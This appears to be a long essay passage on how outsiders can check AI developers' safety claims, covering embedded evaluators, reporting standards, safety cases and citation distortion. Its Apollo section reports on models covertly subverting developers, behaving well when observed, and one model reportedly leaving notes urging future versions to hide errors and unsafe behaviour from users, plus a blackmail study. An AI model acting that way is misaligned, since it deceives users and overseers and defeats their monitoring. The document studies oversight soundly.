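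Goodfire will analyse the internal activity of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer, and will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks like contract work, which seems right. The work may be valuable, but an assessor whose main audience is the company isn't providing an independent check that outsiders can rely on.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims about *subversion*, which here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

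1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, that reasoning would be detectable.

The first claim can't be checked on a finished model. Apollo Research argues that evaluators should follow the whole later stage of training, including the tasks, the rewards, intermediate versions of the model and how the developer responded to warning signs. Suppose a model learns early on that hiding its mistakes earns more reward, and later learns to behave well when it seems to be observed. Tests of the final version might show no problem, while the early records would show where the habit came from. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports a similar case, in which GPT-5.6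 Sol began during its training to leave notes for future versions of itself, advising them to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose Apollo reads a random 3,000 sessions of internal use and finds no attempted subversion. If it would have recognised every attempt, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If it would have recognised only half, that limit doubles to 1 in 500, or 2,000 attempts in a million sessions. Apollo therefore needs to measure how often it misses attempts, for instance by planting some, before it can say much about how rare attempts are.

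For this work, OpenAI will give Apollo relevant code and datasets, training results with the available reasoning and rewards, records from its monitoring systems, and computing power for Apollo's own tests. Apollo will also be able to query intermediate versions of OpenAI's models. The access covers only the agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

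Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims. Each will state its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo couldn't assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

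A separate rule lets Apollo publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if OpenAI provides an *attestation*, a formal statement that the information is true, or if Apollo can establish the point independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in September. Apollo could look for the gap in the monitoring logs and, if it found one, report it without an attestation. If the logs no longer existed, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited the conclusions, but it couldn't publish what the engineer had said.

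There is a case for this rule, since employees can be mistaken or know only part of the story. An attested statement is better evidence than a casual remark because the company has to stand behind it. But the rule also lets OpenAI decide whether some true and damaging information reaches the public. It matters most where no written record exists, which is also when evaluators most need to hear from staff.

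### Does this amount to "employee-like access"?

Several AI safety researchers think OpenAI has broken Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, argues this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but can talk freely only to those OpenAI has approved. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Von Arx is mainly concerned about the limits on access to employees, because employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator can request a document only if it knows or suspects that the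 document exists.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. He described Altman's promise as "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". According to thezvi, OpenAI's stated reason for the firings involved sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, they could make other employees more cautious about talking to evaluators, even when they have permission.

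OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees not yet on the approved list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the key safety claims.

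The critics are right about the promise, because these assessors can't read staff messages or talk to staff without asking permission, as an employee usually can. The restrictions appear in the terms that OpenAI and Apollo published, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the word of the fired researchers, who may have a grievance.

Ahmad may also be right about some of the claims. To judge whether training rewarded subversion, Apollo needs the rewards and the model's attempts much more than it needs Slack. Informal access matters more for the claim that no model has attempted subversion during internal use, since an employee may have noticed something odd that monitoring missed and mentioned it only to a colleague. It matters most for problems nobody has thought to state as a claim. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety policies, which thezvi notes is one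 of the main things an embedded evaluator ought to check.

### What obliges companies to allow checks

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. In the White House accord of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia made a voluntary pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) points out that without uniform rules, evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess. An evaluator that insists on better terms can lose its access. OpenAI says its November agreements support its commitments under the accord. If so, a company can honour the accord while giving evaluators much less than Altman promised.

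A European code of practice for general-purpose AI asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and enough time. Charnock and colleagues note that the code doesn't explain what this means in practice, and they designed their three access levels partly to clarify it. Illinois is due to go further by legally requiring audits from 2028.

Courts can also force companies to produce evidence. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is an allegation, but unlike an embedded evaluator, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents and to order its employees to testify.

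## What may be concluded from a claim that no outsider can check?

Auditors and embedded evaluators examine only a few of the claims that developers publish, and a lawsuit may take years to produce the evidence behind a claim. For most claims, readers have only the document where the developer made the claim.

### How many claims can readers check?

*From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury, 2026) audited 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It used a six-field rubric to assess whether someone could validate each claim using only the information released with it. About 13 of the claims (21%) were directly verifiable. The rest failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer hadn't fully described the test procedure, or outsiders lacked access to something they needed.

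In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims on a three-point scale aligned with OECD policy. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Among safety claims, 26.3% were well supported, 28.1% were unsubstantiated, and 45.6% fell in between.

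Both studies have weaknesses. Chaudhury designed the six-field rubric for the audit and calls the work a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share of verifiable claims could easily be anywhere from 13% to 33%. Mahule's sample is larger, but anyone can publish a model on Hugging Face, so its model cards may not resemble the system cards of leading developers. Mahule's confidence interval for the overall figure (33.5% to 42.8%) accounts for chance in which claims were sampled, but not for differences in how raters would score them. Because so many claims are in the middle category, a slightly stricter or looser rater could change the result a lot.

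The two percentages also measure different things. If a developer describes a careful test in detail but keeps the questions secret, its claim may be well supported and still impossible to check. Neither percentage shows how many claims are false. The most useful result is probably that safety claims had less support than claims in general in Mahule's audit, which rated both on the same scale.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

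Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidential inversion" in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. In most of machine learning, researchers expect more disclosure when a claim matters more, but when the claims are about the safety of advanced models, they often expect less disclosure for the more important ones.

Their remedy is a rule for papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. It would apply when authors argue that a model is below a danger threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit for release, but not when they merely report a score. Authors would list each such claim and assign it to one of three levels:

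- *Public*: authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, so that others can rerun the test. The claim gets full ordinary support.
- *Controlled*: publication would be dangerous, so independent reviewers examine the material in confidence and publish a statement on whether it supports the claim. The claim gets strong but qualified support.
- *Restricted*: even confidential review isn't feasible. Authors explain why, and may use the claim only as context.

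The table below applies these levels to a hypothetical claim that a model is below the threshold for giving novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

| Level | Wording that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Public | "The release version scored 31% on 300 published questions (95% interval 26–36%), below the 40% limit we set in advance. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test." |
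| Controlled | "The release version scored below our limit on 300 confidential questions. A named institute examined the questions, answers and scoring, and found that they support this claim for use without extra tools. Our automatic grader disagreed with experts on 8% of a sample." |
| Restricted | "We ran an internal test that we cannot show to anyone. It did not change our plans. We do not offer it as evidence that the model is below the threshold." |

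Readers would see the same claim whether the developer's test was excellent or careless, so the restricted wording is justified even though it sounds harsh. Readers can reasonably use the claim to decide what to investigate next, or to understand why the developer acted as it did. But a release exposes other people to the risk, and they need a reason to believe the claim that doesn't depend entirely on the developer, which gains from the release.

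Vishwarupe and colleagues use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, as their main case because its disclosure was the most cooperative they could find. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK AI Security Institute and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own evaluations. But key parts of the risk assessment were redacted, the capability tests relied heavily on Anthropic's internal methods, and outsiders couldn't reproduce the results that mattered for safety.

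The levels apply to individual claims, so one system card may contain all three. The UK institute tested Mythos Preview's hacking ability itself, so its findings don't depend on Anthropic's word. Anthropic's policy also promises outside reviewers a less redacted version of its risk reports, and a claim could reach the controlled level if those reviewers said publicly what they had examined and whether it was sufficient. Only conclusions that depend on evidence nobody outside Anthropic has seen belong at the restricted level.

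The proposal also requires authors to give a *scope statement* for each claim, naming the version they tested, the test environment, the components switched on and the remaining uncertainty. Such a statement would have helped with Mythos Preview, where Anthropic later had to clarify how much of its monitoring system the red-teaming had covered.

NeurIPS has not adopted the rule, which would cover conference papers rather than system cards, where developers make most of their release claims. The confidential panel would start with at most five papers a year, each taking 40 to 60 hours of work. Readers can still apply the three levels to a system card by asking who besides the developer has seen the evidence for each claim.

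### What a report can still disclose

A developer that can't publish its test questions can usually publish a lot about the test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 reporting criteria for benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria fall into six groups:

- *Threat relevance*: the danger the test concerns, the scores that would count for or against it, and a sample question.
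- *Construction and grading*: the number and type of questions, who wrote the marking scheme, and how well graders agreed.
- *Elicitation*: the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, and the methods used to bring out its best performance.
- *Performance*: average or best scores, the number of runs and the uncertainty.
- *Baseline*: how people did on the same test, or why no human comparison was possible.
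- *Interpretation*: the overall conclusion, the results that would have changed it, and any disagreement among the people who interpreted the evidence.

Few of these items would help an attacker. In a sample question, the developer can black out the name of the pathogen and leave enough text to show how difficult the task is. If a detail is too sensitive to publish even in redacted form, the developer can show it to an independent body, which confirms in the report that it has seen the detail. STREAM counts such a detail as disclosed.

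In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard, which all three researchers helped to write. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the standard's 23 criteria, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. No report included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a statement of what evidence would have refuted its conclusion. The reports came out before STREAM, so a low score doesn't mean that a company ignored an agreed standard.

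Two examples from Reed and colleagues show how an omission can change what readers conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model was ahead of the experts on three of six tests and about level on the others, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. But it had used a version in which the model picks one answer. On the version that the test's designers recommend, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

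Outside testers have since shown how much can be published about a sensitive subject. In April 2026, SecureBio reported on two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It gave its access dates, the safeguards that were off, the number of questions, scores with their uncertainty, refusal rates and comparisons with experts. It also acknowledged that it hadn't systematically tested whether people could get around the model's refusals.

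Readers also need to know who ran an outside test and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the assessors' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and the access they had. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI has the final say over what its system cards include from outside assessors' reports. A system card's summary of an outside test may therefore be less independent than the test itself.

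STREAM covers only the quality of reporting, so a report on a badly designed test can meet every criterion. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want developers to defend the reasoning too. They argue that anyone who infers from a test that a model isn't dangerous relies on at least three assumptions:

1. The developer has thought of every important way the model could cause harm.
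2. A model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones. This holds only if the tested skill is necessary for the harm, with no other route to it.
3. The testers brought out the model's full ability.

Barnett and Thiergart propose that the developer publish these assumptions, with a justification for each, for outside experts to review. If the developer can't justify one, they argue, nobody should draw conclusions beyond the specific tests. They make a partial exception for misuse by people, as in their argument about upper bounds, but see no current way to justify the assumptions for a model acting on its own.

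They also say that regulators could stop development when the justifications are inadequate. Someone can reject this much larger demand and still accept the case for declaring assumptions. Publishing the list of assumptions takes little work, and readers can use it to see where to look for mistakes even when the test data are secret.

### From a score to a conclusion

*AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) found that the companies usually gave their results and their conclusion but not the reasoning between them. For example, OpenAI said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats. Its o3 model matched or substantially beat experts on three of the four biology tests OpenAI reported. OpenAI didn't explain why such results put the model below its danger threshold, or which results would have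 put it above.

The other companies' reports had similar gaps. Google DeepMind gave no human comparison for its biology tests. Anthropic listed thresholds for Claude Sonnet 4 but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which tests had determined its conclusion. Anthropic had said of an earlier model that one set of biology tests had become too easy for the results to rule out danger. In the Claude 4 report, it said that its models were below the threshold on those tests and didn't mention the earlier warning.

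The companies may still have been right. One reader replied that very high thresholds are defensible, because short tests don't require the long memory and continuous learning that real work does. The trial by Hong and colleagues later gave this view some support, since novices with AI did no better on the core laboratory tasks than novices without it. But a company with a good reason should state it, so that others can test it and notice if it stops being true of newer models.

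Later reports supply part of the missing reasoning. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes human baselines and thresholds for ruling a danger in or out. Readers can see from a threshold which score would have changed the conclusion, though they still need to know why the company chose it. SecureBio explains its reasoning more fully in its account of GPT-5.5, but it was assessing the model's biological abilities and had no release decision to defend. The redactions in the Mythos Preview report show that the reasoning can also be present but hidden. These examples are too few to establish a trend. Reed and colleagues thought reports were becoming more detailed and recommend repeating their comparison on newer ones.

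A *safety case* makes a gap in the reasoning much harder to miss. It is a structured argument from evidence to a conclusion about safety, with every intermediate step written down. British regulators, for example, require one from the operators of offshore oil platforms. A very short safety case for a model like o3 might run:

1. The model answers laboratory troubleshooting questions as well as experts do.
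2. Novices who try to make a pathogen fail mainly because they lack practical skill, and written answers don't give them that skill.
3. The model therefore adds little to a novice's chance of success.

OpenAI's report contained evidence for the first step and a conclusion close to the third. Once the second step is written down, it is clearly the one to check. The developer can support it with a laboratory trial and say what result would refute it, such as novices with the model succeeding twice as often as novices without it.

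The structure is also useful when some of the evidence is confidential, because the developer can publish the argument and mark the steps that depend on hidden material. If the second step rests only on a restricted test, the conclusion is restricted too, however much public evidence supports the first. A separate argument could still support the same conclusion, such as an argument that the model's safeguards would block the dangerous answers anyway, but it would need its own evidence.

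A safety case can still be wrong. It may leave out a danger nobody thought of, and a tidy diagram can make weak evidence look stronger. It mainly helps critics find the step they should challenge.

### When to take a developer's word

Even a complete safety case may rest on observations that readers have to take on trust. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that much of what people know, including much of science, likewise depends on evidence they have never examined. One of his examples was a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have checked one another's contributions. He concluded that if someone has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, that person has good reason to believe the claim. Believing only what one has checked would often be less rational, because a layperson would probably judge the evidence less well than the expert would.

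Hardwig makes a strong case that a claim can be worth something even if we can't check it, but his argument assumes that we have good reason to trust the expert. In later work he stressed that this depends on the expert's honesty, competence, care and awareness of her own limits. Patients rely on surgeons they can't assess partly because somebody else has examined and licensed those surgeons. Readers can look for four kinds of reassurance about an AI developer.

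The developer should be *competent* at the kind of testing it reports. Being good at building models doesn't make a company good at finding their limits, even though its staff know the models better than anyone. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7, according to Stein-Perlman. METR had earlier got 0.51 from the previous model. Anthropic noted that the scores weren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about how well Anthropic elicited the model's abilities.

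The company making the claim should also have a good track record. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on the promises they made in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The researchers could score only behaviour that companies had disclosed, so some may have kept their promises without saying so. A company's record is more useful when it concerns claims of the same kind, such as earlier safety assessments that outsiders later tested.

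Developers should face penalties for being wrong. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is above a danger threshold. If the model is below the threshold, the developer will announce that it is below 95% of the time. If the model is above the threshold, the developer will still announce that it is below 60% of the time, because its tests are weak or because it badly wants to release the model. The announcement then lowers the chance that the model is above the threshold only from 20% to about 14%. If the prospect of penalties made the developer careful enough to cut the 60% to 10%, the same announcement would lower the chance to about 2.6%.

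New laws may make mistaken claims riskier for companies. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warn that companies could face lawsuits or regulatory action if the disclosures US states now require contradict what they tell investors, customers and the public. The risk comes mainly from inconsistency, though, so a company that makes the same mistaken claim everywhere is in less danger. The laws may also encourage vague wording, which was one of the main reasons claims failed Chaudhury's audit.

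A developer's statement is more believable when it goes against the developer's own interest, because the developer would have little reason to make it if it were false. OpenAI's retraction of its advice to use SWE-bench Pro is an example. A developer's claim that its own model is alarmingly capable is a less clear case, since it may also attract customers and investors.

A claim that meets all four conditions can justify moderate confidence. That may be enough for a decision that is easy to reverse, but it isn't enough for releasing a model that could do great harm. A developer has an interest in claiming that its model is safe enough to release, so at least one condition is missing when the stakes are highest.

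### Objections to the strict standard

One objection is that some evidence is too dangerous to share. A full set of questions about weaponising a virus, with correct answers, would help a terrorist. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that controlled review doesn't require publication, and that other fields already use it. Ethics boards read patients' records, cleared scientists review classified research, and security teams examine software flaws before anyone announces them. This answers most of the objection and suggests that evidence no outsider can see should be rare. When no outsider has seen the evidence, often the developer just hasn't arranged a review. Some risk remains, because reviewers can leak secrets and few qualified reviewers have no ties to the companies. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose to address this with fixed terms, access logs and a rule that reviewers withdraw if they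 have recently worked with the authors under review.

Another objection is that the standard penalises even developers who have legitimate reasons for secrecy. If two developers make the same true claim, but one can't share its evidence because of a legal duty to a third party, that developer's claim counts for less even though it did nothing wrong. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that a company's inability to arrange even confidential review "is information about the claim". That goes too far, because the inability may only reflect the company's legal position. A better reply is that the standard grades the evidence available to readers and doesn't accuse anyone of lying. The honest developer loses something, but if readers gave secret evidence full weight, dishonest and careless developers would gain the same benefit by keeping theirs secret.

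The penalty should also apply mainly to reassurances, because a precaution such as delaying a release needs less proof.

The hardest objection is that demanding verifiability favours whatever is easy to verify. A developer can prove that a particular model scored 3% on a particular test, but it would struggle to prove that its staff feel free to report problems, which may matter more. If only provable claims count, companies will measure and publish those and neglect the rest. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, make a related criticism of cryptographic and statistical methods for verifying claims about AI, which require researchers to turn a messy question of governance into a computation. They argue that the assumptions behind this step are often mistaken, which leaves loopholes for dishonest developers and leads people to trust the result too much. Hullman (2026),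 in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, similarly warns that automated review of research can do harm when it uses reproducibility checks to filter out bad science, because a reproducible result can still be invalid.

The standard limits how strongly a developer may state a claim, not which subjects deserve attention. An important claim that is hard to verify can remain a lead, and its importance is a reason to look for better ways to check it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) takes this approach to training data, advising governments not to require disclosures that nobody can verify unless they also create processes for verifying them.

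The other part is to check the inference as well as the number. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers, recommends asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A reader who asks these questions will give a cryptographic proof of a 3% score very little weight as evidence that a model is safe. But the questions don't remove the incentive to study what is easy to prove. Funders and regulators would have to counter that by paying for slower work, such as interviews with staff and long studies of real use, even though its results will never be as easy to verify as a test score.

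## How do unverified claims come to be cited as fact, and what prevents it?

Even when researchers or developers word a claim carefully, other people may repeat it as fact. One author writes that a result may suggest something, another writes that it does suggest it, and a third cites the second without opening the original paper. A qualification can also be lost in a single step, as when most coverage of Anthropic's blackmail study didn't emphasise how hard the researchers had worked to produce the behaviour. Even if each author who repeats a claim has an 80% chance of keeping its qualification, only about a third of the versions five steps later will still have it.

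### How citations build up a claim

The neurologist Steven Greenberg traced this process in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). He studied the belief that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease, patients' muscles produce β amyloid, a protein associated with Alzheimer's disease, and the protein injures them. Greenberg found 242 papers that addressed the belief and mapped the 675 citations between them. Of ten early papers with relevant data, four supported the belief and six weakened or refuted it, but the four received 94% of the citations to the ten.

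Greenberg called this pattern *citation bias*. He also described *amplification*, in which papers with no new data spread the belief further, and *invention*, which includes turning a hypothesis into a fact merely by citing it. He found the same distortions in successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, so they may have affected which research got funded.

Others have since used similar methods. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* examined the citations in 51 follow-up studies of surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Supporters of the surgery cited one another heavily, but a paper that questioned whether it worked received only two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* traced claims about irrigation's role in food production and water use through citation networks of 764 and 2,926 documents,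 and counted how many chains ended in a document that gave no source for the claim or didn't make it at all. Anyone can do this on a small scale by following a claim's citations back until they reach data or run out.

These studies don't show how common the problem is, because researchers tend to choose claims they already doubt. Greenberg examined one belief in his own field. *Micropublications*, a proposal for linking scientific claims to their evidence, says he showed that citation distortion is common, but a study of one belief can't show that. The bias can also be much milder. In research on the health effects of the plastics chemical bisphenol A, *Selective citation in scientific literature* found that papers reporting harm were 1.5 times as likely to receive a citation as papers reporting none. Citation bias also doesn't prove that a claim is false, since authors may ignore a critical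 paper because it is weak.

### After a failed replication

*Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) compared citations of studies from leading journals that three large projects had tried to replicate. *Pandora's Box* reports success rates of 39% in psychology, 61% of 18 studies in economics, and 62% of 21 studies from *Nature* and *Science*. Papers that failed to replicate had, on average, about 153 more citations than those that replicated. The gap didn't change after the failures were published, and only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure. The university's press release said that such papers are "cited 153 times more", which many readers would take to mean 153 times as many citations.

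The gap in citations is less certain than it sounds, because only about seven of the economics papers and eight of those from *Nature* and *Science* failed to replicate, and a few highly cited papers can greatly change the average for such small groups. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science*, an earlier analysis, found that citations didn't predict whether a psychology study would replicate.

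In *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, Clark, Connor and Isch (2023) studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate, and estimated that a published failure was associated with an average fall in citations of 14% over 14 years. Their larger sample may have let them detect a decline that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy missed. But a paper that would have received 100 citations would still receive 86 on average. The 12% figure is more worrying, because it suggests that most people who read those citations won't learn about the failed replication.

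Often there is no replication to mention. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* looked for replications of 89 highly cited clinical studies and found eligible ones for only 24.

Even a retraction may not reach everyone who relied on a result. *Propagation of errors in citation networks* traces the citations of a 2012 *Nature* paper, which claimed that blocking a protein prevents a form of cell death. *Nature* retracted the paper in 2014, after several groups couldn't reproduce the findings. The National Institutes of Health had already advertised an invention based on it for licensing, and the study found no withdrawal of that notice. Later, two papers by unconnected researchers suggested that the original results might have been right. People therefore need to know why a claim was withdrawn, so they can reconsider it if the reason turns out to be wrong.

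### Results that go out of date

A sound result can also mislead people because the models have changed. OpenAI publicly withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified, but researchers rarely withdraw a good study just because its models are old.

METR's trial of AI tools for programmers is a good example. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 developers to list real tasks from software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 246 tasks to allow or forbid AI, then calculated:

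change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers, who mostly used the editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, expected AI to cut the time they spent on their tasks by 24%, and afterwards thought it had cut it by 20%. AI had actually made them take 19% longer. Becker and colleagues warned that the result didn't show that AI was useless in other settings, or that future models would slow down the same developers.

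METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported these results alongside the first trial's:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR considers the new data only very weak evidence of how much AI helped. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. METR thinks the experiment probably underestimates the speed-up because it left out the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI.

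Other evidence doesn't settle the size of the effect. TFD (2026) reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speed-up overall, but a reanalysis can't recover the missing tasks. In a separate survey by METR (2026), people thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. There is good reason to be cautious about such self-reports, since developers in the first trial misjudged even the direction of the effect.

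The 2025 trial is still good evidence about the developers and tools it studied, but it is weak evidence about current ones. Chen and colleagues, writing after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, cite the increase in completion time without giving the trial's date or the models involved. They use it to show that success in a laboratory may not carry over to real work. One past example is enough to support that point, but a reader could easily conclude that today's agents slow programmers down. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* also gives the 19% figure without a date or a model.

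The follow-up has been misread in both directions. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) says it left the estimate for the original developers "essentially unchanged", and lists the two results as −19% and −18%. In fact, the first trial found a 19% increase in time, while the follow-up estimated an 18% decrease. METR's own wording, "a speedup of -18%", makes this mistake easy. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) describes posts that presented the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR had said the data were too unreliable for that. The 18% figure is also wrong, because someone who takes 18% less time on each task completes about 22% more tasks an hour (1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22).

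### Grading the source and the evidence

Other fields have ways to attach a grade to a claim so that people can see how far to rely on it. British naval intelligence developed the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version. An analyst gives the source a letter and the information a number:

| Source | Information |
|---|---|
| A: completely reliable | 1: confirmed by other sources |
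| B: usually reliable | 2: probably true |
| C: fairly reliable | 3: possibly true |
| D: not usually reliable | 4: doubtful |
| E: unreliable | 5: improbable |
| F: can't be judged | 6: can't be judged |

A respected laboratory's surprising new result might be rated B3. If an anonymous forum user points out a wrong answer in a public benchmark and several mathematicians confirm it, the report is rated F1. Separate ratings help because people tend to treat a source's reputation as confirmation. Analysts who use the code can make the same mistake by automatically giving claims from trusted sources high credibility ratings. The code also has separate grades for claims that are possibly true and claims that nobody can judge. Many safety claims with secret evidence belong in the second group.

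Medical panels use a system called GRADE when writing guidelines to rate all the evidence on a question together as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Panels lower the rating if the studies are biased, inconsistent or imprecise, if they concern different patients or treatments from the ones in question, or if unfavourable results probably went unpublished. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large or increases with the dose.

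By these rules, the 2025 METR trial would start at high. As evidence about early-2025 tools, it might drop to moderate because 16 developers gave an imprecise estimate. As evidence about the tools of late 2026, it would fall to low or very low because the models are also different and the follow-up suggested the opposite effect. GRADE requires judgement, so two panels may disagree. But a panel has to state which question it is grading, so it can't unknowingly apply an old rating to new models.

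### Do readers notice labels?

AI researchers mostly use informal labels. On forums such as LessWrong, authors often begin a post with its "epistemic status", a short statement of how confident they are or how much work they did. Anthropic's interpretability team asks readers to treat its informal updates like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. METR publishes some work as "notes", which it describes as unpolished and less thoroughly reviewed than its research posts.

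Kwa (2026) begins one of these notes with an unusually specific label: the assumptions and conclusion are his opinion, others at METR disagree, and Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. He starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, a standard economic model implies that each now gets about √8, or 2.8, times as much research done. Kwa also explains why this estimate could be too high. For example, if AI-written code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job, one version of his model gives only 1.84 to 2.08.

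The label is hard to miss in the note itself, but descriptions of the note elsewhere can easily leave it out. The summary on METR's list of notes gives Kwa's conclusion and mentions his economic assumptions, but omits the disagreement and the unchecked mathematics. People also cited the developer trial without its date, even though the title included "Early-2025 AI".

*Caution, Preprint!* (2022), a study from outside AI by Wingen, Berkessel and Dohle, found that non-scientists considered preprints, which haven't been through peer review, about as credible as peer-reviewed articles. They trusted preprints less when given a brief explanation of the difference, so an explanation seems to work better than a label alone. But the experiments measured what people believed, so they don't show whether readers would pass the warning on. The participants were also non-scientists, and AI researchers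 might respond differently.

The safest place for a qualification is in the claim itself. For example, "In early 2025, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI" is a better summary of the METR trial than "AI slows developers down", which leaves out the date, the participants and the size of the effect. Someone would have to cut words from the longer version to mislead people with it.

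### A record for a lead

A team that relies on many leads can keep a short record for each one. The example below uses METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot in which people sped up a model-training script using one of two randomly assigned Claude models. The last three entries are suggestions for how a team might treat the result.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own working time to match "Opus 4.6’s eight-hour performance", a "1.8x speed-up". |
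| Model and date | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.6. METR published the note on 30 November 2026. |
| Source and its stake | METR takes no payment for such work but gets free use of companies' models. It studies whether AI is speeding up AI research, so a large effect makes its work look more important. |
| Checks done | Less internal review than METR's research posts get. No independent check on record. |
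| Next decisive test | An outside team repeats the comparison with more people and ten new tasks, including some that no program can score. It publishes its analysis plan first. |
| Uses permitted now | Choosing tasks and sample sizes for the next trial. It shouldn't be a premise in a forecast of AI progress, or a reason to release a model or cut staff. |
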